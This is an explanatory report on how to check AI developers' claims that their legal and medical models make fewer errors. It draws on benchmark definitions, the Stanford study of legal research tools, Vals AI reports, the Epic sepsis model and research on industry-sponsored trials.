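# Independent Verification of AI Developers' Reliability Claims for Domain-Specific Models

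## What is a developer claiming when it says a specialised model makes fewer errors?

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) to hospitals, law firms and accountants often say that their systems make fewer errors than general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT. These systems are domain-specific models, meaning AI models or products that a developer has built, tuned or equipped for one field. A reliability claim is a developer's statement about how often its system errs. It can be absolute ("wrong in 2% of cases") or relative to another model, an earlier version, a human expert or current practice. Many such claims concern hallucination, meaning output that is false or that the cited source does not support, though developers define the term differently. Most of the published evidence comes from the developers themselves. Anyone else who wants to check a claim first has to work out exactly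 what it means, and the headline figure rarely gives enough information to do that.

### How a general model becomes a specialised one

Most specialised language models begin as general ones. A developer can train an existing model further on material from the field, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Thomson Reuters, which publishes the legal database Westlaw, made its model Thomson this way. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company started from Qwen3.5-397B, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and that the final three-week training run cost under $450,000 in computing. Sometimes one company specialises a model and another trains it further. *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* (Golden and Mahvar, 2026) explains that Google offers its medical model MedGemma as a starting point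 for other developers.

In retrieval, software searches a specialist library for passages relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model with the question, without changing the model's weights. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* describes the legal version as a language model joined to a database of legal documents. Such a product can fail because the search retrieves the wrong case or because the model misreads a relevant one.

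A developer can also build software around the model, which engineers call a harness. It consists of standing instructions, tools, checks on the output, and rules that send different jobs to different models. Most commercial products combine all of these methods, so two products that use the same model can have quite different error rates.

The system a developer tested may not be the product a customer buys. Thomson Reuters' *Meet Thomson* explains that CoCounsel is the product and that Thomson is a model used in parts of it and not sold separately. Thomson is the default for one CoCounsel feature, a bulk document reviewer, but a customer's administrators can choose a different model there, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* (2026). When the company compared Thomson with rivals that had the same legal library, it used a simpler harness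 instead of CoCounsel's own, as its technology chief, Joel Hron, said in LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026).

General models, which specialised models are usually compared with, have the same problem. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in one widely used index, which blended the older model's answers into Fable 5's score. Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of scores, one with the substitute answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. A developer that wants to show its specialised model beats Fable 5 can use either set for the comparison.

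### The elements of a claim

Suppose a company sells a tool that answers hospital pharmacists' questions about drug doses, and advertises that it makes "40% fewer errors than a leading general model". The company bases this claim on a test of 500 questions, of which the general model got 50 wrong and the tool got 30. Each row below changes only one element of this hypothetical test.

| Element | In the company's test | The change | What becomes of "40% fewer" |
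|---|---|---|---|
| System version | Tool with its drug library attached | The hospital buys a cheaper tier with no library, which gets 48 wrong | 4% fewer |
| Task | Dosing questions | Staff also use the tool to summarise patient charts | No evidence either way |
| Population of cases | Textbook questions | Ward staff type the questions and often omit the patient's weight; each system gets 100 wrong | No difference |
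| Definition of error | A wrong dose | A refusal counts too; the tool refused 40 questions, the general model 5 | 27% more (70 against 55) |
| Severity | All errors count alike | Only errors that could injure a patient count: 12 for the tool, 6 for its rival | Twice as many |
| Who grades | The company's own pharmacist | A stricter outsider finds 20 more errors in each set | 29% fewer (50 against 70) |
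| Comparator | General model with no library | The same model with the same library gets 32 wrong | 6% fewer |
| Sample size | 500 questions | 50 questions, with 3 wrong against 5 | Still 40% fewer, on the strength of two answers |
| Date | January | By June the rival's successor gets 25 wrong | 20% more |

The percentage also leaves out the original error rate. Here the rate fell from 10% to 6%, so a pharmacist gets 40 fewer wrong answers in every thousand. A fall from 1% to 0.6% is also "40% fewer" errors, but it means only four fewer wrong answers in every thousand.

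Claims about errors most easily omit severity, because the standard measures don't account for it. Developers of speech recognition software report a word error rate, which is the number of words the software substituted, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026), a study of software for breast cancer meetings, points out that this measure gives the same weight to writing "a" for "the" as to confusing hypothyroidism with hyperthyroidism, which are opposite conditions. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) notes that a transcript can be 95% correct and still swap one drug for another. Some developers instead report only the severe errors. Pieces Technologies, a hospital software company, advertised a "severe hallucination rate". Such a rate can be sensible to report if the developer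 defines which errors count as severe.

### When the definition of error picks the winner

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark (a set of questions with a scoring rule) called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its first version, which had 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, with health and law among the fields covered. The model under test gets no documents and no search tool, and its instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident. A second model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* stand for the number of replies in each of those groups, the benchmark's three main measures are:

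- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The formula for the hallucination rate excludes correct answers, so the rate describes how a model behaves on the questions it fails to get right. A buyer who reads it as the share of answers that are false will be badly misled.

Suppose two hypothetical models take the same 100-question test. Model A gets 70 right and 21 wrong and declines 9. Model B gets 40 right and 12 wrong and declines 48. The hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly that a model got wrong instead of declining, so it is 70% for A (21 of 30) and 20% for B (12 of 60). But 23% of the answers each model gives are wrong (21 of 91 for A, 12 of 52 for B). B's developer could advertise 71% fewer hallucinations, and A's developer could advertise 75% more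 correct answers. If A improved to 90 right, 8 wrong and 2 declined, its hallucination rate would rise to 80%, even though its wrong answers would have fallen by more than half.

Real models show the same pattern. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured its accuracy at 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Fable 5 and the highest it had recorded. The hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Together, these figures mean that wrong answers rose from about 22% to about 24% of all questions, while the net score did not change.

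The following month the company dropped the questions that had become too easy. On the revised test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it answers about 22% of questions wrongly, or about two-thirds of those it doesn't get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it gets roughly 59% of questions right and 5% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

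Which model is the most reliable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right one. On the figures above, Fable 5.1 ranks above Carbon only for a user who thinks a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Someone brainstorming arguments for a brief might take that view, but a pharmacist would be unlikely to.

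A low hallucination rate can mean very little on its own. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The net score can also mislead. A model that declined every question would score zero, and Jackson and colleagues calculated that this would have ranked it fourth of the 36 models they first tested. The benchmark also allows no tools, so it is of little use for judging a legal or medical product that relies on a library.

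### Three developers' claims from 2026

In May 2026, Corti, a Danish healthcare AI company, launched a speech recognition system that it said had an "up to 93% lower word error rate" on medical terms. Corti (2026) reported an English error rate of 1.4% on these terms, against 17.7% for OpenAI and 18.9% for Parakeet, a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The gap is large enough that disputes over grading would probably not erase it. But the error rate depends heavily on which cases are tested. In the same round of Corti's own tests, the system's error rate on real-world English medical dictation was 4.6%, more than three times as high, according to Speech Technology's *Corti Launches Symphony for Speech-to-Text*.

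In *Which speech recognition models handle medical terminology accurately without requiring domain-specific fine-tuning?* (2026), NVIDIA credits another of its models, Canary, with the "strongest out-of-the-box medical terminology accuracy" and reports a 5.63% word error rate for it on "standard benchmarks". It lists a version of Parakeet at 6.05%, a third of the rate Corti reported for Parakeet. Both companies may have measured correctly but used different versions of the model and different recordings. A hospital could not tell from the two figures how Parakeet would perform on its own wards.

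A month before the speech launch, Corti released a system for medical coding, which means turning clinical notes into standard billing and record codes. Corti said its system outperformed OpenAI, Anthropic and others "by more than 25% in clinical accuracy benchmarks". If a rival assigns 60% of codes correctly, 25% better could mean 75% or 85%, depending on whether Corti meant a relative improvement or percentage points.

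Thomson Reuters gives the fullest account of a test. *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* (Hron and Schwarz, 2026) claims "superior completeness and factuality" for the company's model, Thomson, on 53 legal research questions that the company's own experts wrote. It defines factuality as whether the cited sources support each claim in the answer, and it discloses that language models graded the answers after calibration against experts. It also discloses that Thomson could search Westlaw and the company's other legal content while its rivals could search the open web, which makes the comparison the weak point of the test.

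LawNext asked what happened when the rivals got the same content. Hron replied that four models then scored between 0.81 and 0.91 overall, with Thomson at 0.89, so at least one of the others did better. Those scores mix factuality with qualities such as conciseness. In the company's technical report, Chen and colleagues gave every model the same prompts and tools. They found a legal average of 78.4 for Thomson, 78.3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 73.3 for the Qwen model that Thomson started from. In tax, the nearest of its fields to finance, Thomson averaged 85.1, behind three general models. This evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the announcement: further training raised an open model's legal score by about five points, to the level of a leading general model, and the lead over the web-searching rivals came largely from the library.

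| Claim | What the developer specifies | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Corti, speech recognition | Task, definition of error, names of rivals | Rivals' versions, severity, sample size |
| NVIDIA, speech recognition | Own version, definition of error | Population of cases, severity, comparator, sample size |
| Corti, medical coding | Task, names of rival companies | Rivals' versions, population of cases, definition of error, severity, grader, sample size |
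| Thomson Reuters, legal research | Task, source of the questions, definition of error, grader, sample size | Severity, and how rivals would do with the same library |

Other claims are too vague to check. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* records how LexisNexis, Westlaw's main competitor, moved from promising "hallucination-free" citations to promising fewer hallucinations. Thomson Reuters' *Beyond chatbots* says that CoCounsel's foundation on Westlaw "reduces hallucination risk". The newer phrases are more modest and easier to believe, but they are also harder to test. A single invented case is enough to refute "hallucination-free", whereas nobody can refute "reduces" without knowing how large the reduction is supposed to be and what it is measured against.

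### Who ran the test, and what a repeated score proves

All four results in the table are first-party, meaning the developer ran the test. Such testing has merits. Hron argued to LawNext that a company has to test against the workflows and failures its customers meet, and few outsiders know those as well as the company does. In second-party testing, the buyer runs the test, as when a hospital tries a transcription system on its own doctors. The cases are relevant to that buyer, but they come from only one place. A third-party evaluator is neither developer nor buyer and has no stake in the result.

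In practice the parties overlap. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 before its release in support of Anthropic, and it built the current version of its legal benchmark with Harvey, a legal AI company. That benchmark is unusually strict about errors, as one material hallucination fails an otherwise passing piece of work. Thomson Reuters ran a test designed by Harvey on its own model and its rivals' models. On its product page, Thomson Reuters says that independent academic testing is "underway with partner institutions" and quotes two professors. One of them, Jonathan Choi, asked Thomson's model, ChatGPT and Claude hard tax questions. All three answered correctly, so his comparison cannot support a claim that Thomson's model makes fewer errors, although he preferred its responses, partly for their links to treatises.

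An independent tester can check either of two things. The first is whether the score is reproducible, meaning that someone else who runs the same test gets the same number. This can be difficult even when the model's output stays the same. Behling notes that tests of medical transcription usually rely on separate software to pick out the medical words, so updating that software can change the score of an unchanged transcript. His remedy is a fixed list of 19,373 terms.

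The other question is whether the score predicts how the product will perform in use, which repeat runs cannot establish. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) cites a review of more than 500 medical AI studies, which found that nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that strong model performance in medicine has not consistently led to real-world clinical impact.

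Part of the explanation is that tests tend to leave out the user. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned people either to ask a language model for medical advice or to use whatever else they normally would. The model gave accurate diagnoses and sound advice about how urgently to seek care when tested on its own, but its accuracy dropped sharply when real people supplied the information. People left out details or misread its first reply, and the model gave too much weight to single words and answered similar symptoms inconsistently.

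## What happened when outsiders tested products sold on their accuracy?

In 2024, a team from Stanford and Yale tested legal research tools that their developers had advertised as free, or almost free, of hallucinations. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers had published a test of software that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Both teams found far more errors than the developers' statements had led customers to expect. The developers replied that the tests were unfair, and some of their objections were good.

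### Legal research tools in 2024

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have long dominated the American market for legal research. By early 2024, both were selling AI tools that relied on retrieval from the company's own library. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". Neither company had published evidence for these claims, which Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested in *Hallucination-Free?*.

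The team assembled 202 questions and preregistered them on 22 March 2024, so that nobody could later drop the ones the tools handled well. (They had already run one of the questions, and they reworded a few others during the test. Leaving out the reworded ones made little difference to the results.) The questions fell into four groups:

- Eighty were general questions of law, some of them from a bar exam course.
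- Seventy depended on the place or the date, such as whether employers in one federal circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard.
- Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.
- Twenty-two rested on a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached a solar panel.

The researchers pasted each question into each product by hand, as LexisNexis's terms forbid automated access.

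They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect, meaning that it contained any false information, or "misgrounded", meaning that it was correct but cited a source that did not support it. For example, an answer that says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage and cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right, is accurate. The same answer with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is a hallucination. Refusals and answers without citations counted as incomplete.

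This definition is much wider than the one behind LexisNexis's promise, which covered only whether a linked source exists. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it described a real case that another judge had decided. The citation was genuine, so the answer contained no hallucination under the narrow definition. Magesh and colleagues argued that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read the source to notice them.

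Three people with legal training graded the answers by hand. A fourth, who had seen only the written instructions, regraded a random sample of 48 and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when graders always agree, was 0.77, a good score for legal material.

For comparison, the team put the same questions to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading general model. The table gives the results, with the GPT-4 figures as reported in AI for Lawyers' *Trust But Verify*. The last column, calculated from the others, shows what share of the complete answers were hallucinated.

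| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

All three specialised tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, so the claim that they made fewer errors than a general model was true. Lexis+ AI gave about 60% fewer hallucinated answers. The two Thomson Reuters tools did better than GPT-4 mostly because they left more questions without a full answer. Magesh and colleagues found that when these two tools answered, their responses were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. GPT-4 also gave accurate answers somewhat more often than the Westlaw tool, although with 202 questions the gap of seven percentage points could be due to chance.

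The comparison with GPT-4 has two weaknesses. GPT-4 had no documents to consult, so the test cannot show whether the legal tools would beat a general model with access to the same documents. The researchers also instructed GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", to make its answers comparable with those of the legal tools. That instruction may have led it to answer questions it would otherwise have declined, which would raise its hallucination rate and make the specialised products look better by comparison.

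The tools also failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers. Westlaw's tool often found useful documents but then misread them, and reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinated answers. One answer stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which no state court can do. Several others gave the opposite of what a court had decided. Both companies' main tools did well on the false-premise questions, which many people would have expected to be hardest.

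Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. A single false statement makes the whole answer count as a hallucination, so longer answers have more chances to include one. Westlaw's hallucination rate was nearly double that of Lexis+ AI, but dividing each rate by average answer length, a very rough adjustment, reduces the gap to about a fifth. A lawyer who has to check every sentence may still prefer the shorter answer.

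The paper's acknowledgments name no funder. The authors declared no conflicts of interest but disclosed that one of them, Christopher Manning, advises several companies that work with language models.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, published in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's tool because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The researchers instead tested another of the company's products, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only practice guides written by the company's lawyers. Emily Colbert, the Thomson Reuters executive in charge of that product, replied that the company had never intended it for researching cases and statutes, and had designed it to decline questions its guides did not cover. That design explains much of the 62% in the table.

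LawSites, a legal technology blog, added that the promise of "nearly zero" hallucinations was about the Westlaw tool, which the researchers had not tested. In the original interview, the executive, Mike Dahn, went on to discuss made-up case names and statutes, which suggests that he was using the narrow definition of hallucination.

These criticisms of the first version were fair, but Thomson Reuters was largely responsible for the problem because it had withheld the right product. Colbert said the company gave the researchers access in the days before publication, after they had offered it an advance look at the paper. She was "confident the results will be positive".

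The researchers ran their questions through the Westlaw tool between 23 and 27 May. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that the tool answered 42% of them accurately and hallucinated on 33%. Thomson Reuters had been right that the first test used the wrong tool. The Westlaw tool gave about twice as many accurate answers as the one tested first, and about twice as many hallucinated ones.

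Dahn, who ran product management for Westlaw, then published Thomson Reuters' second reply. He wrote that the company's own tests, which used hundreds of real research questions, showed accuracy of about 90%. Two lawyers graded each answer, he said, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford figure was lower because the researchers had included types of question that customers rarely or never asked.

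He may well have been right. Magesh and colleagues say they chose hard questions and did not try to estimate how often the tools err in ordinary use. They wanted to find out whether retrieval had solved the problem of hallucination, and hard questions are a reasonable way to test that. Their 33% is therefore not an estimate of the error rate for a typical Westlaw customer. But Dahn's post included neither the questions nor the definition of accuracy behind the 90%, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the gap came from easier questions and how much from more lenient grading.

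Even the company's own figure implies that about one answer in ten was inaccurate. That is hard to reconcile with "nearly zero" unless hallucination means only an invented case or statute. Two months later, in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) recommended using the term "errors" instead, because people often define hallucination narrowly as fabrication.

LexisNexis also said that its own data showed fewer hallucinations. Its chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, told Law360 that the company's analysis "suggests a much lower rate", but he gave no number (*Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*). LexisNexis owns Law360, as the article disclosed. Pfeifer also told LawSites that an upgrade in late April had addressed many of the problems. The researchers had finished testing Lexis+ AI on 22 April, so their results do not cover the upgraded version.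 They had noticed the product's answers changing during testing.

LexisNexis still used the study in its advertising. *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024) announced that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers at "more than three times" the rate of Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI. LexisNexis published the post on 1 June, two days after Stanford HAI had updated its summary with the results for Westlaw's tool, the closer competitor. Lexis+ AI's accuracy rate was about one and a half times that of Westlaw's tool. In the same post, LexisNexis restated its promise, which was "not perfection" but only that all linked citations are free of hallucination.

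LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises readers to treat the study with caution because the researchers appear to have tested older versions of the products. The study is still good evidence that the promises of 2023 and early 2024 were exaggerated, but it is poor evidence about either company's current products.

### Legal tests since then

Vals AI, a testing company, has run the main third-party tests of legal products since 2024 and published its first report in February 2025. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) lists seven tasks, including summarising documents and extracting data from them, and four products: Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, Harvey Assistant, vLex's Vincent AI and Vecflow's Oliver. Vals used its own automated system to grade the products' work against reference answers, without identifying which product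 had produced it. Lawyers did the same tasks for comparison.

Vendors chose which tasks to enter, so their averages are hard to compare. According to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*, Thomson Reuters entered CoCounsel in four of the seven tasks, and it beat the lawyers in all four. Oliver's vendor entered it in five, including one that no other vendor entered, and it beat the lawyers in two. Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* advertises CoCounsel's average of 79.5% as the highest of any vendor, while Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores* puts Harvey first overall. A vendor that enters only the tasks its product does well on can have the highest average without having the best product for most of the tasks.

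LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI from the published tasks. Legal IT Insider predicted that people would take this, "rightly or wrongly", as a sign that the results were bad. The results may have been bad, but a company could also withdraw because it thought the tasks were unsuitable or was about to release a new version.

The second report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), covered legal research, which the Stanford team had also studied. A group of large law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers, and in July 2025 Vals put the questions to three specialised products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and the Team version of ChatGPT. Lawyers at an American firm answered the same questions using any tool they liked except generative AI. At least two other lawyers or law librarians then graded each answer without knowing its source.

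The specialised products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, and the human lawyers scored 71%. The specialised products did better on the quality of their sources, averaging 76% against ChatGPT's 70%. Unlike GPT-4 in the Stanford test, ChatGPT could search the web. The two studies used different questions and products, so comparing them doesn't directly measure progress. But the result suggests that a general model with a search tool can match a specialised product on accuracy, and that the specialised product's remaining advantage is the quality of its sources.

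The study doesn't quite show that the AI products make fewer errors than a lawyer, though a developer could easily use the lawyers' result to claim that. The graders gave partial credit, and the lawyers lost marks more often than the products did for short answers that left out part of the reference answer. But the lawyers received fewer scores of zero, and a client might care much more about complete failures than about incomplete answers.

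The test was also easier than real research in one respect, because Vals specified in each question which jurisdiction's law to search. In the Stanford study, citing law that did not apply, such as law from the wrong jurisdiction, was one of the most common faults and contributed to 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers.

The report leaves out the three largest legal research platforms. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) says Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in and gave no reason. vLex agreed to take part but later withdrew, saying the benchmark was not designed for enterprise products. Vals tests a product only with the vendor's approval and lets any vendor withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) confirms that at least one major vendor took the test and then did not want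 its results published.

Vals also discloses that one or more participants are its customers. That doesn't mean the scores are wrong, and the blind grading by outside lawyers is a real safeguard. The withdrawal rule is a bigger concern because it lets a vendor take the test and then withhold results it doesn't like.

General models have continued to improve since then, so a vendor that still compares its product with the GPT-4 of 2024 is using a comparator that is long out of date. As of 28 October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's *Immigration Bench*, a set of 262 expert-written questions on US immigration law, with 75.4%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 72.1%. The leaderboard ranks general models, so it cannot show whether a specialised immigration product would do better.

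### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known medical case is older and involves a much simpler kind of AI. The patient records software that Epic sells to many American hospitals includes a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when it passes a threshold. Epic developed the original version using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before anyone outside Epic published a large test of it.

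In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of a sepsis prediction model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. An external validation tests a finished system on data from places or periods not used to build it. The researchers compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's own hospital in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these hospitalisations, or about 7%.

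The Michigan team measured the model's discrimination, which is its ability to give higher scores to patients who go on to develop sepsis than to those who don't. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

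The AUC describes how well a model ranks patients across all possible thresholds, but a hospital has to choose one. At the threshold Michigan used, the model flagged 33% of the patients who developed sepsis (its sensitivity) and missed the other 1,709. Yet it flagged 18% of all hospitalisations, and only 12% of those involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with the condition.

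The definition of the outcome probably explains part of the gap between the two sets of figures. Karandeep Singh, the senior author, said that Epic had in effect trained its model to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. A model trained on doctors' responses can look accurate in a retrospective test but give doctors little new information.

Epic objected that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. The objection has some force, since patients and record-keeping differ between hospitals. But adjusting the alert threshold only trades missed cases against false alarms and doesn't change the AUC, which already takes every threshold into account.

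In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The new advice makes a single accuracy figure much less informative, because each hospital would be running a slightly different model.

Later studies of the sepsis model added to the doubts without settling whether it was useful. In 2023 Patrick Lyons and colleagues found that its performance varied considerably across nine hospitals in one network, and was worse where sepsis was more common and patients had more coexisting illnesses. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found that its measured accuracy depended on when the predictions were made. The AUC was 0.87 for predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 for those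 made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and close to chance for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, an early sign that the doctor suspects infection.

However, a randomised trial found that patients got antibiotics sooner when staff received an alert based on the Epic model. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran the trial in an emergency department and sent the alert to both doctors and pharmacists. A model with mediocre discrimination may still help if its alerts reach someone who can act on them, so the Michigan figures are stronger evidence against Epic's accuracy claim than against the product's value.

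### Newer medical products

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are two of the most prominent AI tools that doctors use to get answers to clinical questions in ordinary language. UpToDate Expert AI is built on a reference work that hospitals have used for decades. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, from December 2025, Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues compared both tools with three general models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used 1,000 items from two public benchmarks, MedQA, which consists of exam questions, and HealthBench, which grades replies to health conversations against criteria that doctors wrote. The general models beat both clinical tools, and GPT-5 came first.

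Most buyers of a specialised tool would expect the opposite result, but the study has important limits. OpenAI created HealthBench, and an OpenAI model came top. HealthBench also rewards completeness and good communication, whereas a doctor may want a short answer with references. Thomson Reuters made a similar objection when it complained that Stanford had used its product for the wrong job. All three general models have since had successors, so the ranking describes late 2025. The study is evidence against the broad claim that clinical tools are more reliable than general models, but it is weaker evidence of how often either kind misleads a doctor at work.

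In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for the public to ask questions about their health. Within weeks, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai had tested its advice on how urgently to seek care. Doctors wrote 60 case descriptions, and the team varied details such as the patient's background to produce 960 responses. In cases the doctors had classed as emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended too low a level of care 52% of the time.

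OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product and that the company updates it continually. Real users can answer follow-up questions, which might improve the advice. But in the experiment that UCSF CODEX described, a model's accuracy fell when real people supplied the information, so a more realistic test might not have given a better result.

### Which products get tested

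The developers gave similar replies in these cases. Thomson Reuters and OpenAI said the test questions were unlike their customers' own. LexisNexis and OpenAI pointed to newer versions, and Epic said the researchers had skipped a necessary step. Any of these objections could be correct, but usually only the developer has the evidence to prove it. Thomson Reuters knew what its customers asked and had hundreds of graded answers. If it had published even a sample of them, outsiders could have judged whether 90% was a fair figure for ordinary use.

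These cases are not a representative sample, so they don't show that developers' accuracy claims are usually false. Researchers have limited time and good reason to spend it on products that are widely used and boldly advertised. Journalists and other researchers are also more likely to follow up on a finding that a famous product falls short than on a finding that it works as described. Researchers did several follow-up studies of the Epic model after the Michigan result, and they would probably have done fewer if the model had matched its developer's figures.

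Tests that depend on the vendor's consent have the opposite bias to the academic studies, which tend to make specialised products look worse than they are. Companies could stay out of the Vals reports if they expected a poor score, or withdraw if they received one, so the published scores are probably higher than those of the market as a whole. Finding out how often independent tests confirm developers' figures would require comparing self-reported and independent scores for a set of products chosen before anyone knew the results.

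## Do companies get better results when they test their own products?

Drugs and medical devices tend to do better in trials their makers pay for, according to more than 20 years of research comparing company-funded trials with others. Careless methods do not explain the difference. Much of it seems to come from decisions a company can defend individually, such as which rival product to test against and which results to publish. AI developers make similar decisions when they test their own models.

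### Company-funded trials and the rest

The broadest evidence comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. It covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with studies that had other sponsors. Company-sponsored studies were more likely to report that the product worked, with a risk ratio of 1.27 (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 studies with other sponsors favour a product, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies do.

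The overall conclusions of sponsored studies were even more favourable, with a ratio of 1.34, and they agreed with the studies' results less often, with a ratio of 0.83. At that ratio, if 80 of 100 independent papers had conclusions that agreed with their results, about 66 of 100 sponsored papers would. The finding on agreement comes from only six papers, and Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on conclusions as low quality and the evidence on results as moderate.

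People who assess trials usually check for standard safeguards, such as random assignment of patients to treatments and blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most of these checks and better on blinding. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the checks cannot explain the bias. Similarly, a buyer of AI cannot assume that a developer's evaluation makes a fair comparison just because it looks careful and documents every step.

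Trials that compare two active treatments are the closest medical equivalent of a claim that one AI system beats another. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* (Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues, 2015) examined 319 such trials from 2011, each with at least 100 participants. Companies had funded 182 of them. The odds of a favourable result were 2.8 times as high in the company-funded trials. If half of the other trials favoured the new treatment, about 74% of the company-funded ones would. The researchers called only three of the 182 comparisons truly antagonistic.

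Many of the company-funded trials had a noninferiority or equivalence design. A noninferiority trial tests whether a treatment is no worse than another treatment by more than a chosen margin, which is a less demanding standard than showing that it is better. Of the 57 company-funded trials with these designs, 55 got the result the company wanted.

Which company pays for a trial also matters. In *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007) studied 192 trials that compared a statin, a type of cholesterol-lowering drug, with another statin or a different drug. They called one drug in each trial, usually the newer statin, the test drug. Company-funded trials did not favour the test drug significantly more often than other trials. But among the 95 company-funded trials, the odds of a result favouring the test drug were about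 20 times as high when its own maker had paid, though this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 4 to 93). Grouping all companies together hides the bias, because a result that favours one company's drug counts against a competitor's.

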